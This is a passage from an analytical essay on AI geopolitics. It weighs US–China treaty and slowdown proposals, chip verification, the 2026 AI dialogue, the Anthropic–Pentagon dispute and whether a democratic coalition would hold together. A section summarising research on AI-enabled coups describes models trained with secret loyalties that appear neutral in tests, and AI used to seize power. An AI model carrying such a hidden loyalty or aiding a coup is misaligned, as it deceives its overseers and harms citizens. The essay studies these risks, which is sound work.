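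The two sides could go further by sharing control of chips. They could put the largest data centres under joint management, or fit chips with locks that open only when both governments approve a training run. China could then stop the coalition from using those chips against it. This would work only while the jointly controlled chips make up most of the world's supply. A coalition with superintelligence might design better chips and build them elsewhere. But new chip factories take years to build and are hard to hide, so China would at least have some warning.

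Leaving China's nuclear weapons alone may be the strongest guarantee. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coalition would gain 10 by breaking its promise and lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. Breaking the promise doesn't pay if the chance of nuclear retaliation is above

10 / 1,000 = 1 per cent.

An invasion would easily carry that much risk. Sending uncensored AI to Chinese citizens probably would not, since few would believe Beijing would start a nuclear war over it. Nuclear weapons could therefore do much more to back up a promise not to attack than a promise not to meddle.

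The coalition would have to show that it was leaving those weapons alone, for example by limiting its missile defences and its efforts to track submarines. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits on missile defence in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002 after giving the required six months' notice.

Each of these guarantees becomes stronger as the coalition gives up more of its dominance. If China keeps a working deterrent and a veto over the largest data centres, the coalition has agreed to share power and hasn't won in Aschenbrenner's sense. It could have offered to share power before the race ended.

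### The breakout argument

Aschenbrenner called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that governments would take the danger of AI seriously only if they believed superintelligence was near, and then they would also see that a country a few months behind might stay behind permanently. Each would be tempted to start a secret crash program. Even a government that didn't want to cheat might do so in self-defence, fearing that the other was cheating. He concluded that any agreement would be very unstable, at least in the early period around superintelligence. He thought climate treaties had a poor record even though they were dramatically easier.

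In a footnote, Aschenbrenner argued that disarmament to very low levels is much more fragile than the arms control of the 1980s, which left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of nuclear weapons each. If one side had secretly built more, the other could still have destroyed it, and a third country with a few bombs could not have overpowered either. If two countries have 5,000 warheads each and one secretly builds 500, it has 10 per cent more than its rival. If they have ten each and one builds 500, it has 51 times as many. At zero, a single hidden bomb gives its owner a monopoly. He thought rapid technological change also made arms control fragile, and cited the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a case in which disarmament made matters worse.

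The Soviet biological weapons program supports his argument. The 1972 convention banning such weapons had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its program, which employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments had suspicions but learned the program's real scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

The case against him starts from a condition in his own footnote, which says that stable disarmament is difficult *if* a lead of mere months would be utterly decisive. Suppose both countries have stopped at the same level and one starts again in secret. If the other finds out after three months and resumes at full speed, the cheater has a three-month lead. Most estimates from 2026 gave the United States a longer lead than that, and it has not been able to dictate terms to anyone as a result. Cheating becomes much more rewarding if an intelligence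 explosion can begin within those three months. An agreement is therefore easier to keep if governments make it well before AI can do all of its own research.

In *The Abolition* (1984), the writer Jonathan Schell had answered the argument about zero weapons by suggesting that countries without nuclear weapons could still deter one another if each kept the ability to rebuild them quickly. The economist Thomas Schelling replied in 2009 that a dozen countries would then be nervous, ready to rebuild at the first alarm and perhaps to seize or destroy each other's facilities. Countries that paused AI would face a similar choice. If they kept their data centres idle but ready, each could quickly catch up with a cheater, but could also quickly cheat. Dismantling the data centres would slow both cheating and catching up, but it would make a hidden data centre more valuable.

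His argument also doesn't apply equally to both kinds of deal. After an American victory, inspectors would still have to look for secret projects in China, with much the same tools. But a Chinese project discovered late could not overtake a coalition that was years ahead. The coalition's lead would protect it against undetected cheating, as thousands of spare warheads did in the 1980s. This is an advantage of waiting until after victory, but only the coalition would have such a margin, so China would have no protection if the coalition cheated.

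### Would both sides want to sign?

A government that understands the value of winning may still prefer an agreement, because it might lose. Say that victory is worth 1, defeat 0.1 and a catastrophe 0, and that a race has a 20 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. A country that would otherwise win with probability p can expect

0.8 × (p + 0.1 × (1 − p))

from racing. If an agreement gives each side 0.5, the leader does better to sign as long as its chance of winning is below about 58 per cent. An agreement that gives the leader 0.6 and the follower 0.4 raises that limit to 72 per cent, and the follower still gains by signing. If both sides think the chance of catastrophe is 40 per cent, the leader should accept even an equal division unless it is more than 81 per cent sure of winning.

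In this example, a clear leader would refuse equal terms but might accept favourable ones. This partly supports Anthropic's hope that a large American lead would help democracies bargain, though a lead that makes victory nearly certain removes the leader's reason to bargain. The example also assumes that both sides keep the agreement, which depends on inspection.

### Proposals for a negotiated slowdown

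The proposals differ mostly in when development would stop. Otto Barten, who directs the Existential Risk Observatory, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in TIME in November 2024. Countries would agree in advance to halt dangerous training once their AI safety institutes judged that loss of control had become too likely. A government that thinks the danger is remote gives up little by signing. But inspectors would have to agree on when the condition had been met, and by then countries would have the most to lose by stopping.

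*A Narrow Path*, which Andrea Miotti and three colleagues published the month before, calls for countries to act sooner, by preventing superintelligence for 20 years while they build institutions to manage it. Among other things, it would forbid AI systems that improve other AI systems, since these could start an intelligence explosion. This is about the same limit Hendrycks proposed for MAIM, but a treaty would enforce it.

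The strictest detailed proposal is probably *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 is thought to have needed. Governments would register and monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. They would also restrict research into more efficient methods, because these would let a smaller hidden cluster build an equally dangerous AI.

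Other writers would replace the race with a joint project. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill later suggested a looser model, based on the satellite organisation Intelsat. The United States shared Intelsat's system with its partners, and its portion of the votes fell over time from about 61 per cent in 1964. This shows that a leader will sometimes give up control gradually in return for cooperation. The example is less encouraging for cooperation between rivals, since the Soviet Union stayed out and set up its own organisation.

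A joint project would reduce the fear of losing, because each member would own part of the result. It would also bring Chinese and American researchers into the same building, so either government could learn enough to continue alone. Members would have to watch for copied model weights as well as secret data centres.

### What would inspectors have to find?

An agreement can deter cheating if the time needed to detect it and respond is shorter than the time a cheater needs to gain a decisive lead. Hardware gives a rough idea of the cheater's side of this. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If it does useful work 40 per cent of the time, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, somewhat larger than the estimate for GPT-5, would take this long:

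| Hidden H100s | Time for the run | Power, with cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 8 years | 1.4 megawatts |
| 10,000 | About 9½ months | 14 megawatts |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 140 megawatts |

Satellites and electricity records would probably reveal the largest of these, though perhaps not within 29 days if the cheater had built it in advance. A 14-megawatt site looks like an ordinary factory. A cluster of 16 chips, the draft treaty's limit, would need about five years to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations. Those times shrink as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, two years later the 10,000-chip cluster could get the same result in about 32 days.

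Yonadav Shavit described a way to check chips that inspectors know about in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, published in 2023. Each chip would regularly store a fingerprint of the model weights it was working on. The developer would give inspectors a record of its training, and they would take a sample of chips, check that the fingerprints matched the record, and repeat small parts of the training to make sure the record was honest. Sampling is efficient. If a cheater uses 1 per cent of its chips for a forbidden run, inspectors who choose 300 at random will pick at least one of those chips with probability

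1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent.

This doesn't find undeclared chips, so inspectors would also have to track chips from the factory. That is easier because only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. But if the world has 5 million such chips, a missing 10,000 is only 0.2 per cent of the total, and inspectors would need very good records to notice.

Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded in 2025 that governments could eventually combine six largely independent methods of detecting cheating. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, for instance by protecting whistleblowers. If each method caught 40 per cent of cheating and they were fully independent, all six would miss about 5 per cent of it (0.6⁶). Baker and colleagues cautioned that some of the devices did not exist yet and that nobody had tested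 them against a determined opponent. The methods would also fail together if a single security service could intimidate the staff and tamper with the devices.

The proposals would need inspectors to find different things, on different schedules:

| Proposal | What inspectors would have to detect | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional treaty | Dangerous abilities in a model still in training | Within weeks, before the run ends |
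| *A Narrow Path* | AI systems doing AI research inside companies | Before an intelligence explosion, perhaps within weeks |
| Draft treaty of 2025 | Undeclared chips and forbidden research | Within months for 10,000 chips, within weeks for 100,000 |
| Joint project | Secret rival projects and copied weights | Before the copy outgrows the original |

Counting chips is the most promising of these verification tasks. Finding forbidden research is the least promising, because a dozen people working on a new idea produce no heat signature that a satellite could detect. Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore stronger if methods matter more than hardware. For now, AI needs huge numbers of chips, so a verified slowdown looks feasible in principle, but the necessary inspection system would take time to build, and nobody has started.

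### The calls for pacing in 2026

In January 2026 Amodei wrote that nobody could enforce a halt. In September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, whose title resembles that of a July open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. He asked for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Altman, who in 2024 had seen "no third option" besides a democratic or an authoritarian lead, agreed that the industry should pace itself. On 30 November both men published essays urging more caution, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*.

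VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quoted Trump as opposing "globalist regulation" and anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, which his administration calls "super intelligence", or SI. Frudd (2026) reported in *Bessent* that he was open to moderate safety rules, but not if they destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". At a press conference in November, he announced "joint guardrails" with China and said that "whoever wins SI wins". So he was willing to make an agreement with China that left the race as it was.

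Prominent Chinese experts also opposed slowing down. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, said development came first. He wanted restrictions only on systems that might exceed the limits of their design or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said evidence and markets should set the pace, not powerful people with an interest in the result. He compared AI to civil aviation, which has safety standards and mandatory incident reporting. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University thought AI had already begun to improve itself, but DonanımHaber reported that he, too, preferred supervision to a slowdown.

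These are advisers and academics, and the government may decide otherwise, but their position makes a general pause look unlikely soon. A narrower agreement seems more possible. Gao's exception for systems that change their own goals overlaps with what Amodei and Tegmark fear, and Gong's aviation model is close to one Tegmark had proposed.

### The US–China dialogue

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that Chinese and US officials held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States in September 2026. The Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led it. At a summit in Washington soon afterwards, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the talks and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments could not settle on a name for the talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*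 (2026) quotes a White House text that calls them a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and schedules the next exchange "by November", and a Chinese text that calls them an "AI Dialogue" and schedules it "in November".

China has consistently said it supports talks. According to the Chinese account in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi told Trump in September that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Three days later, China's foreign ministry said it was ready to continue the exchanges but wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI (Xinhua, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, 2026). A central UN role is far from an order whose terms a coalition of democracies sets. It is also far from Trump's position, since a system run by the United Nations is the globalist regulation he objects to, or close to it.

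The incident channel is a modest project with practical problems. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then need a common threshold for notifying each other, and technical staff to run the channel. An obvious trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Such a warning is useful if it arrives within hours, before the victim mistakes an accident for an attack. But each side reports on itself, so the channel could not reveal a government hiding a crash program.

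Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 but did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972. A channel can therefore come years before an arms agreement, though it need not lead to one. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. He pointed out that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. So neither side is yet in the position Aschenbrenner's offer requires.

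Technology controls soon hindered the dialogue. On 10 November Bessent said that the next round would cover shared testing methods and a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two days later, China Daily's editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) supported the dialogue but accused Washington of contradicting itself by asking for cooperation while restricting exports. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened the restrictions again, extending them to chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, as NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported.

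Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major operation should begin without human involvement. VOA found that no written statement from the meeting included this. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese account said only that AI should remain under human control and did not mention limits on military systems. Asked what minimal safeguards he and Xi had in mind, Trump said they had not gone into definitions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Xi had made a narrower agreement with President Biden in 2024 to keep decisions to use nuclear weapons in human hands.

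By then, both governments had confirmed 27 November as the date of their next exchange, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Three days before that date, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggested in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that they discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Neither government appears to have published an account of the meeting by early December, so it is unclear whether it took place. Nothing on the agenda that Bessent described would have limited how fast either country builds AI.

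## Would the coalition stay democratic and united?

The sixth premise is that the coalition would stay democratic and united. A coalition could build superintelligence, control it and get its rivals to accept terms, and still lose its own democracy or break up.

South Korea was one of the countries Aschenbrenner wanted in the alliance. On 3 December 2024 its president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got past them and voted 190 to 0 to end it, less than three hours after it began. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it gave part of the credit for ending martial law to citizens who had resisted and to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly. AI soldiers would carry out such orders fully unless someone had designed them not to.

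### What AI could do to the usual checks

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that a few people, or even one, could seize power in an established democracy by using AI that is better than the best humans at weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattack. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. Even dictators now depend on soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, and these people can refuse.

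Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coup needs 20 commanders to obey and each has a 90 per cent chance of obeying. The chance that all of them obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If AI systems that always obey replace 15 of the commanders, the chance rises to 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. Real officers don't decide independently, since one refusal can encourage others, but a refusal won't influence AI systems built to obey.

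Davidson and colleagues also worry about secret loyalties. Someone who helps train a model could make it serve one person while it appears neutral in every test. Armies use many copies of the same model, so a single hidden loyalty could affect all of them. Detecting it would be about as hard as detecting misalignment in a superintelligence, because in both cases the system may behave well until it has a reason not to.

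A third danger is exclusive access to advanced AI. Officials inside an AI project might have systems far better at hacking, planning and persuasion than anyone outside it, and use them to gain power step by step. The secrecy Aschenbrenner wanted as protection against Chinese spies would make this easier in the United States, because judges and legislators can't object to the use of a system they don't know about.

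Automation could gradually weaken citizens' bargaining power. Governments need people to work and pay taxes, which is part of why strikes and tax revolts have forced rulers to give way. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to make countries less democratic, partly because a government with oil money needs less from its people. Income from data centres might have a similar effect. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions may survive such a change.

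### Aschenbrenner's case for the state

Aschenbrenner thought private control was more dangerous. In Situational Awareness he called it quite plausible that the head of a private laboratory with superintelligence could overthrow the US government. He added in a footnote that the laboratory's staff couldn't prevent it because AI would already have replaced most of them. He also noted that AI companies' special governance arrangements had collapsed at their first test, presumably referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman and took him back within days.

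He argued that the American state has a much better record. It could already kill or subdue its citizens, but laws, courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained it. Nobody tries to keep the government's nuclear weapons in check by giving several companies their own.

This is a good argument against leaving superintelligence to a chief executive, but Aschenbrenner's point about automated staff also applies to the government. A president with AI soldiers would no longer need his generals, just as a chief executive with AI researchers would no longer need his human ones, so the generals' willingness to refuse an illegal order would matter much less. Nuclear weapons are also a poor comparison, because superintelligence could help a president arrest a judge or read a senator's messages, which a hydrogen bomb can't do.

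Aschenbrenner's proposal for Senate confirmation would at least ensure that Congress knew the project existed. Senators could reject an unsuitable director, but they would have no say over the orders the director later received, and a president could usually dismiss a director who objected. The independent board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposed, with legal authority to refuse permission for the next step, would be a stronger check.

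### One project or several?

In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) found it very unclear whether centralising Western AGI development would be good overall. A single project would give spies fewer targets and stop Western laboratories racing one another. Its effect on the race with China was unclear, because a longer American lead might ease the race or prompt China to speed up. They tentatively guessed that centralising would be bad because it would concentrate power. They described their work as a rough research note, and wanted people to focus on making either arrangement safer.

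Whether several projects are safer depends on whether a loyal AI can stop a disloyal one. Suppose a single, closely guarded project has a 5 per cent chance of falling into the hands of plotters, while each of four less guarded projects has an independent 10 per cent chance. If plotters need at least three of the four to succeed, their chance is

4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 + 0.1⁴ ≈ 0.4 per cent.

If one is enough, their chance is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent, and the single project is much safer.

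Several AI projects can restrain one another only while their capabilities are roughly equal. The leading American companies were within months of each other in 2026. In a fast intelligence explosion, a lead of months might become too large for the other companies to close, so Aschenbrenner's preference for a single project makes more sense if he was right about the speed. If progress is slower, merging the laboratories would remove a useful check on each of them.

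Davidson and colleagues wanted AI projects to audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their capabilities with several parties. They also wanted governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. The US government had several suppliers in 2026, when one of them refused its terms.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the government and the company came into dispute. Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic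 gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

Hegseth held that a supplier should not have a veto over the military. He told Anthropic in February that its concerns were understandable, but the department had other suppliers who had never raised them. Aschenbrenner's objection to chief executives commanding weapons supports Hegseth, since voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic.

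In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and said his company had never objected to a particular operation. But he argued that current AI is too unreliable for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human. He also argued that "lawful" was too weak a limit on surveillance, because the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and powerful AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

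Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential. Anthropic refused. On the 27th Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth ordered military contractors to end all commercial activity with it (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud*, 2026). OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon the same day.

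The department relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it. The judge, Rita Lin, noted that the department had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban, which made little sense if it feared sabotage. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

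On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the department could still reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse military tasks. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes the dissenting judge, who thought the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

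On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. By June, the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic's technology, MeriTalk reported.

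So the executive branch largely decided how the military would use AI, by changing suppliers. The California ruling still matters, because a government that can ruin a company for criticising it can frighten others into silence. But the ruling came six months after the ban, and neither court had to decide whether mass surveillance or autonomous weapons should be legal. Congress could decide that with a law covering every supplier.

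Anthropic's restrictions were also a weak check. The California court found that they were purely contractual, and that the company could not directly see how the department used Claude or technically enforce the limits. Anthropic's refusal did make the dispute public. In a merged and classified project, the same objection would probably have come from an employee who could not speak publicly, and the public would have had no rival supplier for comparison.

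The case also shows a limit to the remedy Davidson and colleagues proposed. If the government has several AI suppliers, one can refuse without depriving soldiers of AI, but the government can also replace that supplier.

### What happened to the Quebec Agreement

Aschenbrenner expected allies to provide another check, and offered the Quebec Agreement as a model. In 1941 British scientists did much to persuade Washington that an atomic bomb was possible. By early 1943 the American project was far larger than Britain's, and its managers had sharply restricted what they told the British. Churchill appealed to Roosevelt, and the two signed the secret agreement in Quebec on 19 August 1943.

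They promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or share information about it without each other's consent. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work. In July 1945 Britain formally consented to the use of the bomb against Japan. There is little sign that its leaders considered refusing, so the episode doesn't show whether they could have stopped the bombing.

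Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, in September 1944 that full atomic cooperation would continue after Japan's defeat. Roosevelt died seven months later, and American officials could not find their copy of the Hyde Park note. Congress knew nothing of the Quebec Agreement when it passed the Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The Act banned sharing atomic weapons information with any foreign country, including Britain. Its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, later told Churchill that there would have been no such law if the senators had seen the Quebec Agreement.

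In January 1947 the British government secretly decided to build its own bomb. A year later it gave up its right of consent in return for limited technical cooperation, so the ally that was supposed to be a check lost its say within five years. Close nuclear cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had shown it could build the weapons alone by testing an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957.

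A treaty approved by the Senate would be harder to forget than a secret note between two leaders. Allies would also have more leverage if they controlled something the United States needed. Britain had little such leverage left by 1946, but today American AI depends on chip factories in Taiwan and on the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. This leverage might disappear if superintelligence helped the United States replace both.

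Voting rules could also help. In Intelsat, the United States began with a majority of the votes but could not make important decisions alone, because they needed a further 12.5 percentage points from other members. An AI coalition could adopt a similar rule, but it would have to share secrets with more people, which would risk leaks. Klaus Fuchs, who gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the bomb, came to Los Alamos with the British mission under the Quebec Agreement.

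### Allies that depend on American AI

Allied governments have been buying American AI while trying to depend on it less. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in September 2025 that European AI was essential to the continent's future independence. At a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin that November, the leaders of France and Germany called for Europe to rely less on American and Chinese technology.

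South Korea has followed both courses openly. In August 2025 its government chose five teams to build national AI models, with the aim of reaching at least 95 per cent of the performance of the leading foreign ones. In October it signed a technology agreement with Washington, a day after Japan did the same. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that his country was working with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose "between hegemons and hyperscalers". (Hyperscalers are the companies with the largest data centres.)

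The United States gave its allies reasons to worry even before it cut off foreign users' access to Anthropic's models in June 2026. The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule of January 2025 gave 18 allies and partners almost unrestricted access to AI chips but limited access for others, including Poland, a NATO member. The European Commission objected. In December 2025 the Trump administration suspended a three-month-old technology agreement with Britain over trade disagreements. The next month Trump threatened eight European allies with tariffs in an effort to acquire Greenland, then withdrew the threat within days.

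None of these governments has left the American side, and their own models are mostly well behind. But an ally that builds a national model as insurance, much as Britain built its own atomic bomb after 1946, uses chips and researchers that the coalition might have pooled.

### Which countries belong?

The closest existing group to such a coalition is probably Pax Silica, a US-led group formed in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain. Jacob Helberg, a State Department official who had served on the US-China commission, launched it. Its members include Japan, South Korea and Britain. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, both monarchies without competitive national elections, joined in January 2026.

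The Emirates also plan to host one of the world's largest AI campuses, which Trump announced in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. It would have five gigawatts of power, about two-thirds of what Berg and Ho thought an American crash program would need for its largest training run. The administration argues that the Gulf states would otherwise turn to China. American companies would run much of the campus, and Washington could stop supplying chips.

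This is hard to fit into either version of the plan. Aschenbrenner proposed sharing benefits with non-democracies but keeping the largest data centres at home, where a foreign ruler couldn't seize them. Amodei has listed non-democratic countries with large data centres among those that might misuse AI, though he considered them less dangerous than China because they don't develop the leading models. In July 2025 he told his staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the Gulf anyway, and acknowledged that this would probably enrich dictators.

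Critics take such choices as evidence that the coalition is really a group of American partners. China's premier, Li Qiang, warned in July 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He had an interest in saying so, but many poorer democracies might agree with him. Alliance membership is also a poor guide to how a country is governed. Turkey belongs to NATO, and in March 2025 its authorities jailed the president's main rival, the mayor of Istanbul.

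The political scientist Michael Doyle argued in 1983 that established liberal democracies almost never fight one another, which is a reason to expect the coalition to hold together. But he also found that they readily, and sometimes recklessly, fight other kinds of state. A coalition of democracies might therefore keep the peace among its members and still be dangerous to its neighbours.

The proponents don't claim that democracies are always good, and Amodei ranked them second among the possible abusers of AI. They reply that democracies can find and correct their mistakes. The Anthropic case partly supports this, since it is hard to imagine a Chinese company suing the defence ministry over its criticism of the government and winning.

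But democracies can be slow to correct their mistakes. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government began secretly collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, and from 2006 a secret court approved it. The public learned of the program in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about it. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law had never authorised it, and Congress ended it that year. The correction took 14 years, while Aschenbrenner thought an intelligence explosion might take less than a year.
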